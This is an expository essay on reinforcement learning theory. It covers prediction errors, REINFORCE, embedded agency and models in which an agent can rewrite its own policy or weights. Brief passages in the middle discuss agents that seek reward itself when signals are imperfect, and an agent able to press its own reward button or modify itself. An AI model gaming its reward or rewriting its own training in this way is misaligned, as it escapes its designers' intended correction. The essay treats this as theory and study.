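# When an agent's own weight updates count as its actions: embedded agents and the limits of reinforcement

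## Agents, rewards and prediction errors: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries actions without being given the right answers and receives numbers that score the results. A learning procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions with good results become more frequent. In the usual account, the agent's job of selecting actions is entirely separate from the procedure's job of adjusting the agent.

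An agent that runs on a real computer is part of the world it acts on, and so are the weights that determine its behaviour. In principle, the agent could change those weights itself, and the change would then be one of its actions. The familiar claim that better-than-expected results strengthen the behaviour that preceded them may not describe such an agent. Relevant work is scattered across reinforcement learning, the psychology of animal learning and a small theoretical literature on agents that are part of their environments.

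### The loop and its quantities

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. When the agent sees only part of the state, researchers usually call what it sees an observation.

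One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. We can use this example, with invented numbers, to define some terms.

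A *policy* is the rule by which an agent selects actions. In Sutton and Barto's usage, it maps the current state to a probability for each action. When its battery is high, for example, the robot might search with probability 0.7 and wait with probability 0.3. *Weights*, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine how a learning system responds to its inputs. A large neural network has billions of them, but the robot could have a single weight, set at 0.85 for example, where a higher number means more searching. A *weight update* is any change to a weight, whatever the cause, and an *update rule* is the procedure that turns experience into weight updates.

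The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot collects two cans on the next step, one on the step after and none after that, its return is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. The agent cannot know its return in advance, so most methods keep a *value estimate*, written V, which predicts the return from each state. Suppose the robot's estimate is 5 for a high battery and 3 for a low one.

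The *reward prediction error* compares that prediction with what the next step brings:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s the state the agent left and s′ the state it reached. Suppose the robot starts with a high battery, searches, and finds two cans. If the search drains the battery to low, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −0.3. If the battery stays high, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 1.5. The error measures whether the outcome, including the robot's new prospects, was better than predicted, so the same two cans can come with a positive or a negative error.

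Sutton and Barto call this quantity the temporal-difference error. Neuroscientists generally mean the same thing by "reward prediction error", although the phrase also covers the simpler difference between received and expected reward. Sutton (1988) gave the first formal results on temporal-difference learning. These methods learn from the difference between successive predictions, so they can learn before the final outcome is known. Conventional methods of learning to predict had used the difference between a prediction and that outcome.

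The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of convention. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, as are a person's muscles. The computation of reward is too, even when it takes place inside the robot, because it defines the task. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Sutton and Barto also allow actions that are purely computational, such as selecting what to attend to, so an action need not move anything in the outside world.

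The weights are harder to classify as part of the agent or the environment. They are inside the agent in the ordinary sense, but an ordinary agent cannot choose their values. The update rule sets them, and that rule is neither one of the agent's actions nor one of the signals that pass between the agent and the environment.

### From the law of effect to the error signal

The idea that a behaviour's results can strengthen it is older than computers. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. One box opened only when a cat pressed a platform, pulled a string and pushed a bar. The cats clawed at everything at first, but over repeated trials their escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike's law of effect, in the 1911 version that Sutton and Barto quote, holds that responses closely followed by satisfaction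 become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. He later revised the law, partly because reward and punishment turned out to differ in their effects. Learning theorists have argued about it ever since, but some form of it remains a basic principle of the study of behaviour.

The law contains an observation and a causal claim, and it pays to keep them apart. The observation is that cats which have escaped before escape faster. That alone would fit a cat that was merely calming down, or getting hungrier. The causal claim is that the satisfying result did the strengthening. The word *reinforcement* carries the causal claim with it: an increase in the probability of an action in similar situations *because* a better-than-predicted result followed it. Psychologists also require the change to last. A stimulus that excites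 an animal for a minute and leaves no trace in its later behaviour does not reinforce anything. (Sutton and Barto let the word cover weakening as well as strengthening, which is handy for algorithms but strains ordinary English.)

In modern accounts, a reward reinforces behavior when it is better than predicted. Some of the best-known evidence for this comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward processing in mammalian brains. In the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's laboratory, monkeys learned to press a lever for a drop of apple juice after a light came on. Early in training, many of the dopamine neurons fired in bursts when the juice arrived. Later, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. When predicted juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal level at about the time the juice was due. These responses match how a reward prediction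 error would behave.

Recordings of this sort show a correlation. Testing whether the signal causes learning requires producing it artificially. In a 2013 experiment that Sutton and Barto recount, Steinberg and colleagues used flashes of light to trigger dopamine bursts in rats when an expected reward did not arrive. The rats kept responding when they would normally have given up. In a second arrangement, they learned about a stimulus that they would normally have ignored, because another stimulus already predicted the reward. Sutton and Barto read this as convincing evidence that the bursts reinforce behaviour, but add that neither this experiment nor others like it showed that the bursts have the specific form of a temporal-difference error.

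A result often arrives well after the behaviour that produced it, so it can be hard to work out which earlier actions or internal steps were responsible. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky named this the *credit assignment* problem in 1961. One common method for handling it is the eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states and actions that lets a late error still affect what the agent learns about them. Value estimates also help, because a move to a state with a high estimate produces a positive error immediately, long before any reward arrives.

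A behaviour can also change without itself being reinforced. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected from the pellet dispenser, these rats pressed it less than untreated rats from the start, even though sickness had never followed a press. The widely accepted explanation, which some psychologists dispute, is that the rats combined their knowledge that the lever brings pellets with their knowledge that the pellets are now bad. This matters for the argument about weight updates because knowing that an action's probability has changed is not enough to tell us what caused the change.

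In a learning program, we can inspect how reinforcement changes behavior. Sutton and Barto define a reinforcement signal as a number that multiplies a vector to determine the changes to the parameters. In many methods that number is the prediction error. A positive error makes the preceding action more likely, and a negative error makes it less likely. Thorndike had to discover the causal link in cats, but in a program somebody wrote the multiplication into the code, and it runs after each step whatever the agent does. We can call an update rule a *fixed outer rule* if nothing the agent does can change it. While such a rule is in place, the link from error to strengthening is part of the design.

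### Alexei and Emmy

That guarantee depends on keeping the agent away from the machinery. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes this separation as an assumption found throughout reinforcement learning. Under this assumption, the agent and environment interact only through a pre-specified interface of actions and observations, and neither can reach the other's internals. The paper calls the assumption "dualistic" and points out that it fails in the real world, where the agent is a program running on a computer that is part of the environment.

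Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't part of what he is trying to optimise, and he can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to optimise, and her choice of action is a fact about that environment. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. Because she is made of the same sort of material as everything around her, she can alter herself, for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant ask how she could be sure that she changes herself only in ways that help, and that her original goals survive.

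Their formal example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Its policy bases each action on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, whereas Sutton and Barto's uses only the current state. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them could contain it.

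Demski and Garrabrant describe an *embedded agent* as one that lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of the environment. They stress that these features are connected; for example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts. The contrast between Alexei and Emmy extends to learning. Nothing that happens in Alexei's brain when he clears a level is a move in the game, whereas when Emmy learns something, the change in her is an event in the same world as her actions. Other events in that world, including her own actions, can cause or prevent that change.

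Leike and colleagues built a small test of the idea. An agent on a grid earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for every step it takes. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5. The whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, the share of its moves that it makes at random, to 0.9, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Some standard algorithms handle this badly. Q-learning estimates what would be best *if the agent could follow its best policy*, and after the whisky that policy is still to walk straight to the coin, so the estimate misses the harm. Sarsa, a related method, learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including the random moves, and so learns that drinking leads to poor results. The example breaches the dualistic assumption in only one place. The agent's action changes a setting in its own program, but the update rule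 that trains it stays outside the environment and works as before.

### Two levers and one weight

A still simpler, invented case raises a question about the weight itself. A learner has two levers and a single weight, which sets how often it pulls the left one. It also predicts the reward for each pull. When it pulls the left lever and gets more reward than it predicted, the weight changes, and the learner pulls left more often from then on. Anyone watching the levers would call this reinforcement.

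Either a fixed outer rule or the agent itself could have moved the weight. If the rule moved it, the agent did only one thing, pull a lever. That pull is a *world action*, an output that acts on the world outside the agent's own weights. If the agent moved it, the agent has further outputs that raise the weight, lower it or leave it alone, and its policy selected "raise" once the payment came in. The movement was then an *update action*, a weight update that the agent's own policy selects. A log of the pulls, the payments and the weight could be the same in both cases.

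The meaning of "because" in the definition of reinforcement depends on whether a fixed outer rule or the learner itself selects the update. Under a fixed outer rule, the weight stays the same if there is no prediction error, whatever the learner outputs. If the learner selects the update, the error affects the weight only through the policy, and a different policy could have received the same error and left the weight unchanged or lowered it. One could still say that the error caused the strengthening, much as a fire alarm causes people to leave a building, but a full explanation would also have to include why this policy raises the weight in response to a positive error. Because the update is then an action, a later error might also strengthen or weaken the habit of making it, through a rule that would itself have to be implemented somewhere.

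## How a prediction error strengthens an action when the learning rule is fixed

When the learner with two levers gets a better payment than it predicted, it pulls the same lever more often afterwards. If a fixed outer rule moves its weight, we can calculate how much more often, and see where the prediction error enters. The clearest case is a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the weights of a policy directly. The policy here depends only on the current state, and the update rule is:

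change in weights = α × δ × ∇ log π(a|s)

The step size α is a positive number that the programmer picks, and δ is the prediction error. The policy gave probability π(a|s) to action a, which the agent took in state s. The last term, the gradient, is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry measures how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as that weight increases. Together, the entries give the direction of weight change that most increases the agent's chance of repeating the action.

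Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out this family of rules and named it REINFORCE. In place of δ, he used the reward minus a *baseline*, which can be a prediction of the reward. Actor–critic methods learn a value estimate alongside the policy and use the temporal-difference error instead of this difference, so they can update the policy after every step.

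### One pull of a lever

A small change in the weights changes log π(a|s) by roughly the inner product of the gradient and that change. (To get an inner product, multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results.) Since the update is itself a multiple of the gradient, this gives:

change in log π(a|s) ≈ α × δ × ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖²

The last term is the squared length of the gradient, which cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares. α cannot be negative either, so to first order, a positive error cannot make the chosen action less likely. This approximation holds when the step is small enough that the gradient hardly changes along the way. In a large network, a big step can overshoot and make that action less likely.

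In this example with invented numbers, the left lever is A and the right lever is B. The learner's single weight θ sets π(A), the probability of pulling A, through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^−θ), which turns any number into a probability. The weight starts at 0, so π(A) is 0.5, and α is 1. The learner predicts a reward of 0.5, pulls A and receives 1.

- The prediction error is δ = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
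- The gradient of log π(A) is 1 − π(A) = 0.5.
- The weight changes by 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so θ is now 0.25.
- The probability of pulling A rises from 0.500 to 0.562.

The first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.125 in log π(A), and the actual rise is 0.117. If the pull had given no reward, the error would have been −0.5, and θ would have dropped to −0.25 and π(A) to 0.438.

The same error strengthens an action less when the action is already likely. If π(A) is 0.95, the gradient is 0.05, and an error of 0.5 raises the probability by about 0.001. A reward also has less effect as the learner's prediction improves. If the prediction rises to 0.75 after the first pull, a second reward of 1 gives an error of 0.25 and raises π(A) from 0.562 to 0.589. Once the learner predicts the full reward, the error is zero and further rewards of 1 leave π(A) unchanged.

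This learner is an example of what Williams calls a Bernoulli-logistic unit. Each weight of such a unit changes by α(r − r̄)(y − p)x, where r̄ is the predicted reward, y is 1 if the unit chose A and 0 if it chose B, p is the probability it gave to A, and x is the input attached to that weight. In the calculation above, x is always 1. If the learner pulls B and receives nothing, the change is (0 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25, and π(A) again rises to 0.562. A is strengthened without being pulled because, with only two actions, weakening one has to strengthen the other.

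### The average update and the single update

Williams's first theorem is that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, and that if all weights share one step size α, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward. Expected reward is the sum, over the actions, of each action's probability times its average reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities, so the gradient of expected reward is the sum of each action's average reward times the gradient of its probability. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of expected reward is therefore the average, over actions sampled from the policy, of the reward times the gradient of the action's log probability, and each step supplies one sample of that average.

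A single sample can easily move θ in the wrong direction. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and lever B on 30%, while everything else stays as before. A rewarded pull of B or an unrewarded pull of A lowers θ by 0.25, which strengthens B, the worse lever. This happens on 30% of first steps. The other 70% raise θ by 0.25, so the average change is 0.1 in favour of A, as the theorem requires.

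The strengthening is cruder when the reward is delayed. Williams's version for longer tasks applies a single reward, at the end of an episode, to every step in it. If a program wins a game despite a blunder on the tenth move, the win strengthens the blunder along with the good moves. Over many games the blunder becomes less likely, because it occurs more often in defeats.

The baseline changes individual updates but not their average, as long as it does not depend on the chosen action. In the average, such a baseline multiplies the gradients of all the action probabilities equally, and those gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one. The theorem therefore holds for a baseline of 1,000 as well as for a baseline of zero, which means making no prediction.

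Suppose A always pays 1, B always pays 3, and θ starts at 0. Without a baseline, a pull of A raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.622, although A is the worse lever, because any positive reward strengthens the action that preceded it. The average update favours B only because a pull of B moves θ three times as far in the other direction. With a baseline of 2, a pull of A gives an error of −1 and a pull of B an error of +1, and both move θ by 0.5 towards B. The average update is the same with or without the baseline, but the baseline removes the noise.

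In simulated problems with ten levers and rewards centred on 4, a policy-gradient learner without a baseline did markedly worse than one that used its average past reward as the baseline. Williams reported a general belief that comparing rewards with a baseline improves performance, though his analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

So a rule can learn from rewards without predicting them. With a baseline of 1,000, nearly every pull of either lever would weaken that lever, but the learner would still improve on average, though very erratically. When the baseline is a prediction, it determines which individual actions the rule strengthens, namely those with better-than-predicted results.

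### Actions that the learner did not take

A large network uses the same weights in many situations, so an update after one action also alters the probabilities of others. For any action b in any state s′, the first-order change is:

change in log π(b|s′) ≈ α × δ × [∇ log π(a|s) · ∇ log π(b|s′)]

The dot stands for the inner product. For the action just taken, the two gradients are identical, so the product is the gradient's squared length, as before. For any other pair, it can be positive, negative or zero.

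Suppose a lamp hangs over the levers, and the learner has a second weight, w, that counts only when the lamp is on. Both weights start at 0. With the lamp on, the learner pulls A and gets an error of 0.5, which raises both weights to 0.25. π(A) is now 0.622 with the lamp on and 0.562 with it off, although the learner has never pulled a lever with the lamp off. If the learner instead had only the weight w, with an input of +1 for lamp on and −1 for lamp off, the same pull would have lowered π(A) with the lamp off to 0.438.

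The inner product determines which situations count as "similar" in the definition of reinforcement, and these may not be the ones that look similar to a person. Two states that look alike may have gradients at right angles, while seemingly unrelated states may share most of their weights. (Theorists study a closely related quantity, the neural tangent kernel, to work out which behaviours a network learns quickly.) An action's probability may therefore rise as a side effect of reinforcing something else, even when the rule is fixed.

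Methods that learn the values of actions fit the usual description less well. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks at random. Suppose the estimates are 2 for A and 5 for B, and a random pull of A gives a reward of 4. The error is +2, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate for A rises to 3. B's estimate is still higher, so the probability of pulling A does not change. If B's estimate had been 2.9, the same update would have turned A from a rare choice into the usual one.

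Many of these programs also store past steps in a memory and train on random samples from it. The error may then concern a pull from thousands of steps ago, which the learner made under a policy it no longer has. Because the program calculates the error using its current estimates, a pull that brought more reward than predicted at the time can produce a negative error when it is sampled again, if the estimate has since risen above that reward. The rule is then correcting a prediction about an old action rather than directly strengthening the action just taken, and better predictions may or may not lead to better behaviour.

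All these methods learn only from the experience they get. A third lever that would give a reward of 100 has no effect on a learner that never pulls it. Similarly, if a program can follow either of two branches, the gradient reflects what the branch that ran contributed to the output and carries no information about how the other would have done. In 2,000 simulated problems with ten levers each, a learner that always chose the lever with the best record so far found the best lever in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first tries of the best lever were disappointing and it never went back. So an agent with a fixed learning rule still has a good deal of influence over its own weights, because its actions select the experience the rule works on.

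### Whether the agent pursues the reward

In all of these updates, the reward is a number that scales a change to the weights. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that it is usually wrong to describe a reinforcement learner as an agent that tries to maximise its reward, as people often do. In his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it shapes the computations that select actions, and what the agent ends up pursuing depends on those computations. He also argued that designers should treat a reward function as a schedule of reinforcement rather than a statement of how good each outcome is.

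In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin as it acts, so the update strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". The update doesn't automatically make the AI care about the button. Under Turner's test, an agent pursues reward if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward.

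The formula supports part of this. Reward enters only through the prediction error δ, and the gradient depends on what the network computed in the state it was in. But we can't work out from the formula what a trained agent will pursue. One policy might put rubbish away because it expects a reward, and another because it is built to seek out rubbish. If they act identically during training, they collect identical rewards, and positive errors strengthen either one.

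Turner's critics replied that the two policies will sometimes act differently. Real reward signals are imperfect, and when they reward something other than the intended task, a policy that aims at reward gets more of it, so training should favour that policy over time. Turner answered that selecting for a property need not produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally set out to maximise theirs. And if the goal in a training maze is the only red object, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching red objects.

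That answer works while reward and task coincide. It is weaker once the agent meets cases where they differ and already has some idea of what earns reward, because the rule can then strengthen reward-seeking behaviour. Turner partly conceded this in 2025. He wrote that he had not appreciated in 2022 that a language model's initial training on text could give it thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

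Other critics objected to the breadth of the claim. Reinforcement learning is a type of problem more than a single technique, they pointed out, so very little is true of all its agents, and "will not necessarily pursue reward" would be safer than "will not". A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the environment to plan. REINFORCE is one of them. He accepts that AIXI, which plans explicitly for reward, would pursue it. (He has a separate argument about an agent that could press its own reward button, but it depends on the agent foreseeing the update.)

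In November 2022 he also corrected his account of reinforcement. In his first version, reward reinforced the computations that came before it. He now considered this too narrow, because reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and this can involve more than strengthening existing computations. In the lamp example, the weight w was zero when the learner made its rewarded pull, so the lamp had no influence on that choice. But the input was active, so the update raised w to 0.25, and the lamp influenced the learner from then on. The update created a new cause of lever-pulling, since there was no earlier computation involving the lamp to strengthen.

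### Bad choices and bad aim

A prediction error is a single number, whatever went wrong. But people seem to respond differently to the same disappointment depending on what they blame for it. A tennis player who loses a point on a passing shot may have chosen the wrong shot or hit the right one badly, and only a wrong choice is a reason to choose differently next time.

Parvin, McDougle and colleagues (2018), in *Credit assignment in a motor decision making task is influenced by agency*, studied this with a version of the two-lever problem. Participants chose between two targets on a screen by moving a pen towards one of them, with their hand hidden from view. One target was safer and the other riskier, but their expected points were always equal. For example, the safe target might at one point give 10 points with a 90% chance of a hit, and the risky one 90 points with a 10% chance. The experimenters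 had fixed the hits and misses in advance, so within wide limits a participant's aim made no difference.

People usually prefer the safe option in such problems. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that this preference reversed when people chose by reaching and could attribute a miss to poor aim. One possible explanation was an automatic signal from the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum registers a *sensory prediction error* when a movement's visible result differs from the expected one, and this signal might weaken the effect of the missing reward. The alternative was that the participants' beliefs about the cause of a miss produced the reversal.

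In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the researchers weakened the sensory signal by waiting two seconds before showing people where their reach had landed. This reduced the preference for the risky target, but so did showing them immediately and then pausing two seconds before the next trial. The longer time between choices was therefore a simpler explanation than the weaker signal.

The second experiment separated the two explanations. It had 80 participants in four groups, and each person made 400 choices. Half were told that misses depended on how accurately they reached, and half were told that misses happened by chance, depending on the target. Within each half, one group also saw a cursor appear midway between the targets after every miss, wherever they had aimed. These participants' reaches drifted away from the cursor over time, which shows that it triggered the automatic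 signal.

The instructions changed people's choices. Participants who blamed the target favoured the safe target, while those who blamed their aim had no consistent preference. This sense of agency clearly affected choice (F(1,76) = 13.83, p < 0.001), but the cursor had no detectable effect (F = 0.08, p = 0.78).

Parvin and colleagues then fitted a learning model with two step sizes, one for the estimated chance of a hit and one for the estimated payoff. People who blamed their aim had a smaller step size for the chance of a hit, but the step size for payoffs did not differ reliably between the groups. This makes sense if people regard their own misses as random and therefore not very informative about the next attempt.

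We should not put too much weight on one experiment. The earlier study gave a similar instruction and found no effect, perhaps because it showed people a cursor near the target they had chosen, which may have convinced them that they were in control regardless of the instructions. The researchers also inferred the step sizes from people's choices, and they could not tell whether a belief in poor aim shrinks the error signal itself or reduces the signal's effect on the estimates.

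Either way, the results do not show that people choose how to update themselves. A fixed learning rule can take a belief about causes as an input, just as α in the update rule could depend on the situation. The participants' beliefs changed what went into the rule, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they could change the rule itself.

The derivation for the two levers also assumed a fixed outer rule. The learner's output affected the update only by determining which lever it pulled and the reward it received. If the weights change by some other amount u, log π(a|s) changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient with u, which can be negative even when δ is positive.

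## Where a formal model can put the weight update

How a model defines the agent, its policy and its actions determines whether anything other than a fixed rule can supply the change u. One episode with the two levers can be described in four ways. The learner starts with a weight θ of 0 and a prediction of 0.5, pulls lever A and receives a reward of 1. Afterwards θ is 0.25, the prediction is 0.75, and the probability of pulling A has risen from 0.500 to 0.562. These numbers are the same in all four descriptions, but the descriptions differ on whether the agent changed, whether the update was one of its actions and whether the reward reinforced anything.

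### A policy on states and a policy on histories

In the earlier calculation, the policy mapped the current state to a probability for each action. The lever problem has only one state, so the policy is a pair of probabilities, and an outside rule replaces one pair with another. If we identify the agent with its policy, this update changes the agent. But the agent's only actions are "pull A" and "pull B", so the update is not one of them. The payment reinforced pulling A in the ordinary sense, because the prediction error made that action more probable in the same state.

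A policy can also map the whole history to an action, as AIXI's does. Take this recipe: start with θ at 0 and the prediction at 0.5, run the update formula over every pull and payment so far, and pull A with the probability that the resulting θ gives. The recipe covers every history in advance. The probability of pulling A is:

- 0.500 before any pull
- 0.562 after a pull of A that paid 1
- 0.438 after a pull of A that paid nothing
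- 0.589 after two pulls of A that both paid 1

None of these entries changes when the learner pulls a lever. The payment only determines which entry applies next. Learning then means executing one fixed policy, and the weight summarizes the past so that the program doesn't have to reprocess it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use policies of this kind and apply the point to two standard algorithms. In their framework, Sarsa and Q-learning do not modify their policies. Each follows a single policy on histories, even though its map from states to actions keeps changing. (Their policies return one definite action, so a learner that acts at random fits the definition only if we count its random draws as part of the history.)

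Whether the payment reinforced anything now depends on what we mean by "similar situations". If a situation is a whole history, it never recurs, because every step makes the history longer, so no action can become more likely in it. If two histories count as similar whenever the current state is the same, the earlier answer still holds, but the reinforcement is a pattern across the policy's entries rather than a change to the policy.

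Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that a system learns only if the mechanism that produces its output can itself change. He denies that depending on history is enough, and one of his examples is a program that tries one of two outputs, keeps it if a reward follows and otherwise switches. The program's behaviour depends on its past, but Räz calls it "nothing more than a database" because its designers settled in advance how it would respond to every possible history.

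But the lever learner can also be described as a fixed function from histories to outputs, so the difference Räz wants has to lie in how a machine computes the function, by looking up a stored answer or by adjusting a weight. This difference matters in practice. With two levers and two possible payments, there are more than a million possible histories after ten pulls, and a stored table would need an entry for each, while the learner stores two numbers. Räz makes a similar point about mazes, where the number of layouts that a stored table must cover grows exponentially with the number of squares.

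### A transition inside the agent

We can also describe the agent by its internal state, meaning everything inside it that can vary. A transition rule gives the probabilities of the next internal state, given the last one and the latest observation. The internal state alone determines the action. The lever learner's internal state contains θ, the prediction, and the current choice of lever. When the payment of 1 arrives, the rule changes the state from (0, 0.5, A) to (0.25, 0.75, next lever).

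The update now happens inside the agent, by the agent's own rule. It still isn't an action, because actions in this model pass to the environment, and θ never does. The agent's state changed but its transition rule did not, so whether the agent changed depends on which of these we identify it with. The payment reinforced pulling A by raising θ, which makes the agent more likely to pull A.

Modellers usually divide the internal state into weights, which change slowly, and activity, such as the momentary signals in a neural network. They use "learning rule" only for whatever changes the weights. But a network can also keep a record of recent rewards in its activity, and so favour lever A for a while without any change to its weights. A modeller could also put the update rule into the internal state, so that experience can change it too. A further rule must then govern that change, and the top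 rule stays fixed however many levels the modeller adds.

### An action that names the next policy

So far the learner has had no way to decline the update. In Everitt and colleagues' model of policy self-modification, it has one. The model has a finite set of world actions, a finite set of percepts (observations, including any reward), a set of names, and a function ι that assigns a policy to each name. The agent's action at time t is a pair:

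aₜ = (ǎₜ, pₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is a world action and pₜ₊₁ is a name. At the next step, the policy ι(pₜ₊₁) takes the whole history, including the earlier choices of policy, and produces another pair. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. If there is only one name, the model reduces to an ordinary agent.

The lever example fits this model if the learner can also wait. Each policy is named after the weight it uses, so policy "0" pulls each lever with probability 0.5. At step 1 it outputs (pull A, "0"), which keeps the same policy for step 2, and the learner receives the payment of 1. At step 2 it outputs (wait, "0.25"). From step 3 onwards, the learner follows policy "0.25" and pulls A with probability 0.562. The learner has to wait a step because an agent in this model chooses its next policy before it sees the result of its current world action.

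The update is now an action, so a different starting policy could have output "0" or "−0.25" after the same payment. The model alone therefore doesn't determine whether a good payment reinforces the pull that preceded it.

Everitt and colleagues credit similar models to Bill Hibbard and to Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Orseau and Ring called the names "programs" or "codes". Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) defines a self-modifying policy as one that maps a history to an action and the next self-modifying policy, repeating a definition from his paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Like Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard wanted to know whether an agent would choose to modify itself, and proved theorems about when it would not.

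Everitt and colleagues use a counting argument to rule out the simpler approach of dropping the names and letting the agent choose from the set of all policies. Suppose there are N policies and the agent can choose any of them.

1. The history records which policy the agent chose, so there are at least N different histories.
2. A policy assigns an action to every history. Even with only two actions to assign, there are at least 2^N ways to do this, and each of them is a policy.
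3. So N would have to be at least 2^N. But 2^N is always greater than N, even when N is infinite.

If there were three policies, for example, there would have to be at least eight. Names avoid the contradiction because they don't have to cover every policy. A natural choice is to use computer programs as the names and let ι be the interpreter that runs them. There are fewer programs than policies, so some policies have no name and the agent can never select them.

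The argument fails at its first step for Hibbard's version, where histories record actions and observations but not choices of policy. If there are as many policies as real numbers, there are equally many ways to assign an action and a policy to every history. Hibbard's definition of the set of policies is still circular, because it refers to that same set. He allows the circularity to be resolved with a set of programs "or in some other way".

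An agent that chooses its policy still does not control everything inside it. The function ι stays fixed, and Hibbard describes Orseau and Ring's agent as changing its own program while running on hardware it cannot alter. Hibbard's own agent also cannot choose its predictions. It would have to use its present predictive model to judge whether another was better, so it learns its predictions from past data. Hibbard counts this learning as part of the agent's definition, not as an action. Under the same arrangement, the lever learner's prediction would still rise automatically from 0.5 to 0.75, even if the change in θ became a choice. A fixed procedure would produce the prediction errors, and the agent would decide what to do about them.

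Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's percepts do not depend on which policy it names. The environment therefore has no access to the agent's internals, unlike in models where the agent is part of the world.

| Model | What stays fixed | Did the agent change? | Was the update an action? | Did the payment reinforce pulling A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on states, with an outside rule | The update rule | Yes | No | Yes |
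| Policy on histories | The policy | No | No | Yes, if histories with the same current state count as similar |
| Internal state with a transition rule | The transition rule | Its state did; its rule did not | No | Yes |
| World action paired with a policy name | What each name refers to | Yes, if it named a new policy | Yes | Only if the policy in charge responded by naming one that pulls A more often |

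A single running program can fit several rows of the table. Even the learner that names its policies fits the history row if we look only at its pulls, because its starting policy and the history determine how likely each pull is. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent gains control and understanding. A learner might at first only observe that its weight has moved, and later be able to move it. To tell when a weight change is the agent's action, we need a test that doesn't depend on notation alone.

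### What makes an internal change an action

Everitt and colleagues give two examples of self-modification. A humanoid robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover drives into a rock that damages its computer. In their model, both machines have selected a new policy, though most people would say that the robot changed itself and the rover had an accident.

Under a thin test, an internal change is an action if the agent's own mechanism produced it. Taken literally, this is too broad, because in the internal-state model the agent's transition rule produces every change inside the agent. Every such change, including every weight update, would then be an action.

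Räz defends a stricter version, in which agency requires control and an agent has control only if it owns the mechanism that leads to its action. It comes to own the mechanism by learning, and it needs no reasons or intentions. His test case is a program called projective simulation, which gets from inputs to outputs through a network of weighted links. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first it moves each way with probability 0.5, and rewards then strengthen the links that led to successful blocks. Räz concludes that the program's early outputs are not actions, because the designers set the probabilities and a random generator picked each move. He counts its later outputs as rudimentary actions, because the probabilities now come from the program's own experience.

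By this standard, the lever learner's first pull was not an action, although the payment reinforced it. The update was not an action either, since Räz regards a constant learning rule as the designers' doing. That seems right for a fixed outer rule, but the distinction is hard to maintain. Räz attributes more control to a version of the program that adds new links to its own network, even though designers also wrote the rule for adding links. He treats the remaining doubts about such programs as a matter of degree.

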